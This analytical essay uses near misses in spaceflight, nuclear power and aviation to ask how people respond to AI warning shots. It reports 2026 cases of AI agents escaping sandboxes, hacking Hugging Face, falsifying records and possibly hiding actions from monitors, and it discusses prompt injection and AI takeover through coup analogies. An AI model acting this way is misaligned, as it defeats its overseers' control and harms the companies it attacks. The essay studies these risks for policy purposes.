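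NASA's original rules forbade the tank to shed any foam that could endanger the shuttle. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that photographs showed foam loss on 65 of the 79 flights with pictures available. On at least six flights before Columbia's last, large pieces had come off the same ramp on the tank, near the struts that held the shuttle. NASA had missed the loss on two of those flights until the board asked it to look again.

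NASA managers came to treat foam strikes as a maintenance matter because technicians could replace the damaged tiles between flights. In October 2002, two flights before the Columbia accident, a large piece of foam hit one of the boosters. NASA had classed every earlier loss of this kind that it noticed as an anomaly, which required engineers to fix the problem or show that it was safe before the next launch. This time managers only asked for a study, and then postponed its deadline until after Columbia's planned return.

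The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette, in which a player takes each survival as a sign that the next turn is safer. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought this comparison was possible only in hindsight, because someone playing Russian roulette knows that the gun is loaded, whereas NASA's engineers judged each flight separately and believed it was safe. They stopped launching, sometimes for months, when they saw a problem that could plainly destroy a shuttle, such as faulty wiring, but they ignored dangers that looked minor.

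NASA had also tried to learn from Challenger by setting up systems for tracking anomalies, bringing astronauts into management and creating a new safety office. But the safety staff at each centre still depended on the programmes they oversaw for funding. According to Vaughan, who worked for the Columbia board, later budget and policy decisions undid other improvements. She also points out that the first inquiry had put most of the blame on individual managers, who then moved or retired while their successors faced the same pressures.

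### Experiments on lucky escapes

Case histories like these overrepresent disasters, because people rarely write long reports about ignored warnings that led to nothing. Experiments avoid this problem. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested whether people judge a lucky escape as a success.

In one experiment, NASA staff, space contractors and students read about a manager who had cut corners on an unmanned spacecraft, for example by skipping a review to save time. The manager's decisions were the same in every version, but the outcome differed. In one version, the mission went well. In another, a design flaw caused trouble, but the spacecraft survived because it happened to be at a favourable angle to the sun. In a third, the same flaw destroyed it. Participants rated the lucky manager almost as highly as the one whose mission had gone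 well, and well above the one whose spacecraft had failed.

In another experiment, participants steered a simulated rover on Mars. They learned that there was a 95% chance of a severe sandstorm, and that driving through it had a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels. Half of them also read that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. Dillon, Tinsley and Peter Madsen later reported that about three-quarters of this group chose to drive on, compared with 13% of the others. Both groups gave the risk as 40%. The rover's history had made people more comfortable with the same risk, so telling managers the correct risk may not undo the effect.

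A rover's past survival can be evidence that it is tougher than its designers thought. But the participants did not claim to have lowered their estimate of the risk, so this kind of learning cannot easily explain their choice. Their decisions were also hypothetical.

Near misses can also make people more cautious. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, used stories about hurricanes and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People took more risks after an earlier escape if they saw it as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions if they saw it as one that almost happened. For example, a storm that leaves your house untouched is less reassuring if a tree has crushed the car next door.

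Evidence from real evacuations is also more hopeful than evidence from the laboratory. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a study of two hurricanes in 1996. Officials had told people in South Carolina to prepare for Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. The researchers expected fewer people to leave when Hurricane Fran approached some weeks later, but found no such effect. Unlike NASA, people in South Carolina had no launch schedule to meet.

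### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

An organisation can also understand a near miss correctly but fail to tell the people who need to know. On 24 September 1977, at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A misleading gauge led the operators to think the system had too much water, so they cut back the emergency pumps. After about 20 minutes they realised what had happened and closed a backup valve. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power and was not damaged.

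In February 1978 Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, warned in a memo that the same mistake at higher power could uncover the core. He proposed that the company tell operators to keep the pumps running. Colleagues in another department had questions about the wording, and the proposal went unanswered for months.

On 28 March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, another Babcock & Wilcox plant. The operators saw a similar reading and cut back the pumps. They took more than two hours to close the backup valve, and about half the core melted.

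Unlike the managers in the shuttle cases, Dunn had drawn the right conclusion, and the fix was a page of instructions. The fix failed because no one had a duty to pass it on and the plants' owners had no way to find out about it. AI companies could easily repeat this failure. If one company learns that its agents can use a package server to reach the internet, every rival with a similar server needs to know, but publishing the details would also reveal weaknesses to attackers and competitors.

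### Where near misses lead to changes

American civil aviation learned the same lesson from a crash. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a Virginia mountain, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood a clearance to descend. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same clearance and narrowly missed the same ridge. United had warned its own pilots but not those at other airlines.

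The government responded with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has collected more than two million reports since 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics use it to report their own mistakes. The FAA pays for the system, but it asked NASA to run it, because few pilots would admit mistakes to the agency that can take away their licences. NASA removes names before sharing a report. If a pilot broke a rule by accident and reported it within ten days, the FAA normally imposes no penalty.

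The National Transportation Safety Board, which is separate from the FAA, investigates crashes and serious incidents. It doesn't regulate airlines or sell aircraft, so it can blame the FAA as freely as it blames a manufacturer. It can only recommend changes, but the FAA can ground a whole fleet.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's precursor programme, which began in 1979, instead treats every significant fault at a plant as a partial accident. Its analysts estimate how likely the fault was to lead to core damage, given the safety equipment that was still working. A fault counts as a precursor if that chance was one in a million or more, and as a significant precursor if it was one in a thousand or more. An event can therefore be rated as serious even if it caused no harm. By this method, the manager in the experiment would get no credit for the sunny position that saved the spacecraft.

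| | Who can report a mistake safely | Who judges how serious it was | Who can stop operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| US airlines | Pilots, controllers and mechanics, through NASA | An independent board | The FAA |
| US nuclear plants | Plant workers, under legal protection | The regulator's analysts | The regulator |
| Space shuttle | Engineers, through their own managers | The project that built the part | The same managers who had to meet the schedule |

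The systems in the first two rows also fail sometimes. In October 2018, software on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX in Indonesia kept pushing the plane's nose down, but the crew landed safely with the help of an off-duty pilot. The crew's written report left out much of what happened. The next day the same aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA let the model keep flying, and a second crash five months later killed 157.

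Davis-Besse had another near miss. In 2001 the regulator's staff suspected cracks near the top of the reactor and drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of the year. The owner asked for more time, and the regulator let the plant run until mid-February. Workers inspecting the reactor then found that acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel of its lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The regulator had the power to stop operations and a programme for learning from precursors, but it still agreed to the delay.

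No one can say how much of the improvement in air safety comes from reporting, since engines, training and navigation also got better. But the Davis-Besse and TWA cases show that, before such reporting systems existed, an accident could happen even though someone already knew how to prevent it.

### Early alarms about AI

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, argues that people who are waiting for a warning shot will not recognise one. A warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition it did little harm, so anyone can call it a minor bug that engineers have already patched. A weak system's attempts to deceive or threaten someone will also look clumsy, even funny, like a small child's threats.

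Gwern's example is Sydney, as Microsoft's Bing chatbot called itself in early 2023. It threatened users and said it would report them to the police. Microsoft restricted it, and it became an online joke. Gwern compares this with the Cold War's nuclear near misses, which some people cite as proof that the weapons were never going to be used.

Gwern's point is persuasive about Sydney, which could not have carried out its threats. It is weaker for the 2026 intrusions, which competent agents carried out against real companies and few people found funny. The hurricane experiments also suggest that the conclusion people draw from a near miss depends partly on whether they can see how close the harm came.

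Yudkowsky and Soares write on the If Anyone Builds It website that they expect people to stop responding to repeated alarms about AI. They call this the "Lemoine effect", after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who claimed in 2022 that the company's chatbot was conscious. The first people to raise an alarm tend to be the most easily alarmed, and they raise it too early. Others rightly reject the claim about the current system, and afterwards treat the question as settled. An AI system's escape attempt then gets little attention if it is only slightly more determined than the last one.

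Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that a large shock would do better. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, some biosecurity experts had warned about laboratory leaks and about research that makes viruses more dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a small chance that a leak started the pandemic should have been enough to end the riskiest work. By August 2025 that work was continuing largely without limits around the world, although the US government seemed inclined to stop paying for it. They suggest that politics may have made the problem harder to solve.

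The comparison is imperfect because COVID-19 was a disaster with a disputed cause, which makes it better evidence about attribution than about near misses. A confirmed lab leak might have led to a ban. Still, the case shows that uncertainty about the cause gives people who want to continue a reason to delay action, and the first reports of an AI incident will usually be uncertain.

Yudkowsky and Soares add a problem that aviation does not have. After a fire killed three astronauts in Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers could trace it to probable causes such as damaged wiring and a cabin full of pure oxygen. AI developers cannot trace a model's bad behaviour to its causes in this way, so they retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare. An investigation of an AI incident might therefore establish what happened but not why. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board said much the same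 of NASA's engineers, who understood what the foam and O-rings were doing but never why.

Some writers already see normalization of deviance in ordinary uses of AI. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) discusses an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger about prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI system reads. The system may then follow those instructions instead of its user's. Developers know about the flaw, but many still give such systems access to private files. Willison worries that nobody will care until an attack does enough harm to make headlines.

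OpenAI's handling of its agents before the July attack was similar in some ways. The company noticed signs of trouble in May, June and early July and continued its tests each time. Each decision was easier to defend because the previous one had apparently done no harm. But this happened within two months rather than four years, and the staff may have misunderstood what they saw. OpenAI also later paused much of its work with its most capable models, whereas NASA never paused over its O-rings before Challenger.

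### Whether repeated failures would teach or numb

If hardened defences made misaligned systems attempt takeover early, people might see many failed attempts. The effect would depend on whether each failure made people more or less likely to act on the next.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people have a 20% chance of acting on the first failed attempt. If the chance stays at 20% for each later attempt, the probability that they will have acted by the fourth is about 59%. If each failure raises the chance by half, that probability is about 90%. If each failure halves the chance, it is 33%, and further attempts would never raise it much above 35%. In this last case, almost all the chance of a response comes from the first two or three warnings.

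Hardening may make people more likely to discount near misses. When a filter stops an AI system at the first barrier, the security team can accurately report that the defences worked. But this presents the attempt as a disaster that did not happen, and participants in the hurricane studies took more risks after near misses of that kind. A system that gets through nine barriers out of ten is a better warning, although nobody would want to let that happen on purpose.

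An organisation's response also depends on the type of harm. NASA grounded the shuttle for faults that could obviously destroy it but kept flying with faults that seemed only to wear out rubber or chip tiles. Organisations would probably treat an AI system that tried to disable a power grid like the first kind of fault, and one that copied some files and left notes on a server like the second, even if both systems had the same aim.

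The nuclear method judges an attempt by how likely it was to cause serious harm, not by how alarming it looked. If 80 of the cases in which OpenAI allegedly lost control of its agents each had a 1% chance of causing serious and lasting harm, the chance that at least one would do so was about 55%. If each had a 0.1% chance, it was about 8%. A year without such harm is consistent with either estimate. To choose between the two estimates, analysts would need the company's records to work out what else would have had to go wrong in each case for such harm to follow.

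## How companies and governments responded to the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. This put AI companies and governments in a position similar to NASA's when it kept flying the shuttle after finding burned O-rings. OpenAI halted some of its training twice, and members of Congress proposed new laws within days. By early December, both pauses had ended and Congress had not passed any of the proposals.

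| Date | Response | Legal force | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | House members propose the AI Kill Switch Act | None unless it passes | Still a bill |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a training pause | None | Ended in August |
| 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive calls for a slower pace | None | Companies still building more advanced models |
| 16 September | A senator tries to fast-track an "emergency button" bill | None unless it passes | One objection stopped it |
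| 20 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | None | Ended on 1 October |
| 25 September | The US and China agree to hold talks on AI | None | Leaders met on 19 November |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a White House accord | None | First deadline on 31 December |
| 30 September | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirms an investigation | Can compel evidence, but sets no safety rules | Open |
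| November | California sues OpenAI | A court could order changes | No ruling |

### Pauses and promises

OpenAI announced its first pause five weeks after the attack. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had also moved resources to safety work. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the two-week pause stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models meant for release. The company restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August.

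About three weeks later another agent got out of its sandbox during training, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. According to the Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), during the pause the company had teams of agents try to break out of their closed environments, repaired the flaws they found and cut off internet access. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October.

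In a statement quoted in ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI admitted that the agents had escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet, but said they had found no easy route that would also have hidden them from its monitors. The day before, METR and Redwood Research had reported several weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes.

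This pause therefore mostly hardened OpenAI's defences. Closing the gaps that agents could escape through was worthwhile, but the work OpenAI described does not explain why its training produced agents that looked for them.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In it he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. The heads of Google DeepMind and xAI also agreed with Amodei, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

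Amodei had earlier said that much stronger regulation should wait for clearer evidence of imminent, concrete danger, so the incidents may have changed his mind, though there were other possible causes. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned, warning that AI could "kill us all in a decade", and AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors.

### Washington's response

The AI Kill Switch Act came two days after OpenAI's admission. Its sponsors, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, want developers of advanced AI to maintain a way to suspend or shut down their systems. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies. Such a switch works only on computers the company still controls, which is why the players lost in the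 Washington exercise based on *AI 2027*.

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed a separate AI Emergency Button Act, which would leave companies in control of the switch. On 16 September he asked the Senate to speed it up by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. Rand Paul, another Republican, blocked it, arguing that a broad rule might apply to search engines and medical software. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) adds that Paul offered a committee to study the risks instead, and that Kennedy rejected it as a further delay.

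President Trump had already dismissed the industry's calls for restraint. On 14 September he called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could not rush AI legislation. The House then had only a week left before its midterm election break.

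Trump preferred an agreement with the companies. On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists its four layers:

1. Each company monitors its models during training and use, partly to stop them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
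2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and fixes problems.
3. An outside auditor checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board reviews the audits and enforces repairs.

The first layer addresses what happened in July, and the outside auditor is a safeguard that NASA's launch managers lacked. But no regulator enforces the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", and none of the four layers requires a company to report an incident to the government. The board committee also answers to a company that loses money when it delays a model.

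On 3 December officials and the companies agreed that each company would have its internal team and outside auditor in place by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the board committees should also have met by then. If the companies keep to this timetable, the first auditors will start work more than five months after the attack on Hugging Face.

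The FTC, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can compel companies to hand over documents and testify. Baker Botts connects the FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic to the year's AI intrusions, but Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (September 2026) that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The companies would therefore have faced at least some of this pressure without that disclosure.

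The talks with China are at an early stage. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments would meet by November. Before Trump's trip to Shenzhen that month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aims included sharing ways to test advanced models and setting up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). After the meeting, Bessent described an understanding that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). That understanding would do little about an agent that escapes from a commercial test, but the alert channel might help.

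### The bills waiting for the new Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others. It would also let the government limit how fast companies increase their models' abilities.

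The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican backer. It would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to come into force. If Trump signed it in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028. A company that released a model every four months would release four more in that time.

The president may not sign the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democrats' Senate majority at 56 to 44, short of the 60 votes most bills need and the 67 needed to override a veto. Still, the bills show that the July attack remained a political issue after the summer. In December, the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) quoted a campaigner for compulsory audits who was more optimistic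 about federal regulation than a year earlier, partly because the public had become more engaged.

### Experts who blamed poor security

Some experts thought the July attack showed carelessness more than a new kind of danger. In the Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI bot’s rogue attack rattles industry leaders, policymakers and consumers*, Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, said that even the most sophisticated agent does nothing until a person gives it an objective. She called the companies' security "insufficient" and wanted independent testing. Timnit Gebru, an AI ethicist, accused companies of turning bad practices into marketing.

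The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that institutions could control AI much as they control other technologies. According to The Indian Express, they have since conceded that companies neglected basic controls more than they had expected and that agents have become better at exploiting weak environments. They still don't think people are losing control, because the agents were working on assigned tasks and people could intervene. They think the case for slowing development would become much stronger if AI systems began to defeat serious attempts to contain them.

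These critics disagree with Amodei's diagnosis, but most of them also want companies to change. Narayanan and Kapoor would hold developers responsible for harm done by their agents even when nobody intended it, which is close to what the SAFE AI Act proposes. Their threshold for slowing down is harder to apply, because a company can nearly always find some error after an escape, so each escape can look like another case of weak containment. OpenAI, for example, attributed the September escape to a configuration error.

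### Public opinion before and after July

Americans were already wary of AI. In a YouGov survey covered in Axios' *Americans distrust AI giants* (2023), 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. In a poll described in The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025), 77% wanted businesses to get AI right even if that slowed progress. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that August, reported in Futurism's *The Average Person Is Far More Scared of AI Than Excited*, 67% expected AI to have consequences beyond human control. In December 2025, eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*.

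The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that after July, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. A September survey in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most people worried that AI models would harm people on their own initiative, but very few wanted to stop AI completely.

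One poll question was about the present pace and the other was about what voters would prefer, so these figures cannot show whether July changed anyone's mind. The difference between 72% and 64% does not mean that concern had fallen.

The issue may have become more important to voters, even if their opinions stayed the same. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres, whose demand for electricity and water worried many communities. Politicians who responded mainly to those votes could limit where companies build data centres without changing how companies test their models.

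### Eight conditions for an effective warning

In August 2026, supporters of a halt to AI development published a framework online that lists eight conditions a warning shot must meet to prompt an effective response. The table applies them to the Hugging Face attack. The judgements in the last column are debatable.

| Condition | The Hugging Face attack | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Likely: the event happens at all | It happened | Yes |
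| Timely: there is still time to respond | People could still shut the agents down | Probably |
| Visceral: it makes a strong impression | Nobody was hurt and no public service stopped | Mostly not |
| Sudden: people experience it as one moment | It took a weekend, but the details emerged over months | Partly |
| Unexpected: it goes beyond what people thought plausible | It surprised some sceptics, while others had predicted something like it | Partly |
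| Attribution: people see AI as the cause | OpenAI confirmed it within ten days, but some critics blamed its security | Mostly |
| Backlash: people turn against further AI development | Many wanted a slower pace, few a halt | Partly |
| Response availability: a suitable policy is ready and has backers | Several bills existed, but the president opposed regulation | Partly |

The weakest result is for the visceral condition. In 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, which then shut its pipeline. Drivers queued for petrol and the White House became involved, although the attackers never touched the pipeline's controls. A 2015 attack on Ukraine's power companies was more sophisticated and cut off about 230,000 people, but only for a few hours, and it made little impression outside the security profession. The July attack was also technically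 remarkable, but ordinary people lost nothing by it.

Backlash is the most contentious condition. The framework treats a response as weaker if it aims to make society more resilient rather than to restrain AI development. By that standard, OpenAI's improved sandboxes would be a diversion, and so would most hardening. Someone who thinks developers can learn to build safe systems would instead count better sandboxes as part of an effective response. Still, the condition identifies a real difficulty for the hardening claim, because if defences stop an attack and people respond by buying more defences, they may never examine how developers train the systems that attack.

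The last condition also depends on whether people have already tried the easier policies and found them inadequate. In July they had not tried independent audits under a national agreement. If agents break into another company after the accord's auditors have started work, it will be harder to argue that the companies can police themselves.

### What would change sceptics' minds

A forecasting study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues brought together people who disagreed about the risk from AI and looked for evidence that would narrow their disagreement. The most promising would be a finding by an evaluation group that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown without help. Sceptics expected this to raise their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. They expected a series of worsening incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of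 damage to raise it only to 0.25%.

If those answers were consistent, the sceptics thought the finding had at most a 10% chance of happening, because a 10% chance of rising to 1% already accounts for their entire 0.1% estimate. The finding would therefore surprise them and they would treat it as strong evidence, but they started so low that a tenfold increase would leave them at only 1%. A second, independent finding of the same strength would raise their estimate to about 9%.

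The July agents did not clearly meet the study's condition, because those that lost access mostly waited. A sceptic could therefore consider the attack serious and still have little reason to revise an estimate of 0.1%.

However, people can act without agreeing on the probability of disaster. The sceptics' starting estimate of one in a thousand is also the level at which America's nuclear regulator rates a fault as a significant precursor to core damage. The comparison is loose, because the regulator's standard applies to a single fault at one plant. But it suggests that the sceptics and the worried may disagree more about how frightened to be than about which precautions are reasonable.

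### Preparing for the next incident

A California law in force since January 2026 already requires developers of the most capable models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. As enacted, the law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt in July, but the agents falsified records during a test of their hacking skills, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the attack qualified.

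The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The voluntary code that accompanies it suggests reporting a serious security breach, such as a model copying out its own weights, within five days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours. The United States has no equivalent federal requirement, although the Associated Press lists mandatory reporting among the leading proposals in Congress.

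Deadlines like these usually run from when a company discovers an incident, so they would not have shortened the months OpenAI took to notice two incidents that it later rated critical. OpenAI also announced its own disclosure system in September, but because it writes the rules, it can decide which cases the public hears about. California alleges that OpenAI has kept most of its cases private.

Governments have done less to plan for an emergency in which an AI is still at large. House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November, which Lau and colleagues describe as a rapid-response body that would assess the causes of an incident and advise Congress. It would have no power to stop a system. The FRONTIER Act, as first introduced, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a company's AI development if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk", but the secretary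 would have to decide what counted as one during the crisis, probably while the company disputed the evidence.

Some people who study warning shots want to settle such questions in advance. Officials could agree now, for example, that there will be a pause of a stated length if an auditor confirms that a model has copied itself to an outside server. They would then find it harder to explain the event away. But people might come to treat anything short of the agreed event as acceptable, much as NASA's engineers did with their 0.090-inch limit on O-ring damage.

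## What failed coups and their aftermath suggest

The AI agents that broke into company networks in 2026 were trying to pass a test, so their behaviour is poor evidence of how a system that wanted power would respond to stronger defences. Coups are better evidence. In a coup, people inside a state try to seize power from a ruler who commands far more force than they do. They use the access their jobs give them and prepare in secret, and the ruler may dismiss or arrest them if they wait too long. A misaligned AI system would be in a similar position inside the company that built it.

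### How often coups succeed

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne 2011) counts illegal and open attempts by the military or other members of the state elite to remove a country's leader. (This is Jonathan Powell, not the Robert Powell who modelled wars between states.) An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, so the Soviet coup of August 1991, which removed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days, counts as a failure. The paper lists 457 attempts, 227 of them successful. By the end of 2023 Powell and Thyne's list had grown to 491 attempts and 245 successes. In August 2026 they added an attempt in Niger and announced substantial revisions, so the totals will change.

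For the period from 1945 to early 2026, the *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois's Cline Center lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies, which it defines as plots thwarted before they became attempts. About 54% of the attempts succeeded, or 41% if the conspiracies count as failures.

A 50% chance of success is poor for people who may face prison or execution if they fail. A plotter who values winning power at 1, punishment for a failed coup at −1 and their present position at 0 should act only if the chance of success is above 50%. If the plotter also expects a 60% chance of being purged if they do nothing, and values a purge at −0.8, then staying put is worth −0.48 and a coup is worth trying at any chance of success above 26%.

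Plotters may knowingly accept even odds, but the success rate would be the same if half of them had a 90% chance and the other half had a 10% chance and misjudged it. The lists also leave out anyone who wanted power but never saw a good enough opportunity. Attempts occurred in only about 4% of the years in which countries could have had one, and no one can tell how many potential plotters in the other years were loyal and how many were waiting. Coup records therefore cannot settle whether a patient AI system would reveal itself.

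### Coup-proofing

In *Coup-Proofing*, RAND analyst James Quinlivan (1999) studied how Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria practised coup-proofing, which he defines as "the set of actions a regime takes to prevent a military coup". Their rulers gave the most sensitive posts to relatives and to people of their own tribe or religious group. They built a second armed force alongside the regular army, and set up several security agencies to watch the army and one another. They also encouraged professional skill in the regular army and funded all of these measures.

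Coup-proofing appeared to work well. Quinlivan counts 55 coup attempts in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, half of which succeeded. He counts 15 successful coups in Syria alone between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Assad took power there in November 1970 and still held it when the article came out.

But Quinlivan chose governments that had survived. Albrecht's *The Myth of Coup-proofing* used data on the whole region from 1950 to 2013 and found that coups had become rarer, but the risk that a long-serving ruler would fall to one stayed constant, even where the ruler had taken precautions. Plotters struck either just after a change of ruler or late in a long reign, when the ruler was losing power. The early attempts fit the idea that plotters act before new defences are ready, and the late ones fit the idea that they wait for a weak moment.

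### Whether rival forces provoke attempts

The closest historical test of the hardening claim is Erica De Bruin's research on counterbalancing, in which a ruler sets up presidential guards, militias or armed police outside the army's command. For her book *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), De Bruin used more than 2,200 documents, memoirs and news stories to record the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years (De Bruin 2021, *6+1 Questions*). She included rulers who lost power as well as those who kept it.

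Counterbalancing made coup attempts less likely to succeed but not less common. Attempts became more likely in the year after a ruler created a new rival force. De Bruin argues that this is because officers resent losing money, status and influence to the new force. According to a Hamilton College summary, she concluded in an earlier conference paper that counterbalancing often provokes the coups it is meant to prevent.

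The effect depended on the kind of force, as The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État* reports.

| New force | Risk of an attempt in the next year | Case in the book |
|---|---|---|
| Popular militia | Higher | Mali, where officers overthrew Modibo Keita in 1968 |
| Intelligence service | Higher | – |
| Presidential guard | No significant change | Ghana, where the army and police overthrew Kwame Nkrumah in 1966 |
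| Militarised police | No significant change | Sierra Leone and Cuba, where the rulers survived |

An intelligence service is the nearest equivalent to audits and monitoring of AI systems, because it raises the risk that plotters will be found before they act. Under the stopping rule, a higher risk of discovery leads plotters to act sooner, and the result for intelligence services fits that. The result for militias fits De Bruin's explanation better, since a militia mostly threatens the army's status, and an AI system might not care about status.

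De Bruin accepts that causation may run the other way, because rulers who already fear a coup are more likely to create new forces. This alone could produce a large difference. Suppose half of all rulers face an 8% risk of an attempt each year and half face 2%, and that 30% of the first group and 10% of the second create a new force. Even if the new forces had no effect, the rulers who created them would face an average risk of 6.5%, compared with 4.6% for the others. The differences between kinds of force count somewhat against this explanation, because a frightened ruler might create any of them. But a militia may be quicker to raise than a trained police force, so it may appeal most to rulers in immediate danger.

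The evidence that attempts fail more often is stronger. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, also examined 16 individual attempts, of which 12 failed, usually because some soldiers had cause to resist. Members of a presidential guard expect the new rulers to disband them, so they fight for the current ruler. The difficulty of coordinating several forces mattered less.

Companies that use AI models to monitor other AI models rely on something similar. A monitoring model has a reason to resist a takeover only if the takeover would leave it worse off, and a copy of the plotting model might lose nothing.

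An example with invented figures shows how much each of De Bruin's findings contributes. Over ten years, 100 countries each have a 4% yearly chance of a coup attempt, and each attempt has a 50% chance of success, which is close to the historical record. In this example, a rival force cuts the chance of success to one in three, and creating one raises the chance of an attempt to 6% for that year only.

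| | Attempts | Succeed | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival force | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| One rival force, which provokes nobody | 40 | 13 | 27 |
| One rival force, which provokes attempts in its first year | 42 | 14 | 28 |
| A new rival force every year | 60 | 20 | 40 |

In the third row, nearly all of the extra failures are attempts that would have happened and succeeded without the defences. Defences can therefore produce many more visible failures without making anyone strike early. In the last row, provocation continues every year and cancels the protection, unless each new force further lowers an attempt's chance of success.

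Other researchers also doubt that counterbalancing prevents coup attempts. Jerg Gutmann, an economist who had tested many proposed causes of coups, wrote in a review of the book that his own work had left him unconvinced that it does, though he wished De Bruin had compared her measures with older ones. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) found that the best precaution depends on who is plotting, since senior commanders and junior combat officers have different motives and opportunities. A defence that deters one group may therefore do little to deter the other.

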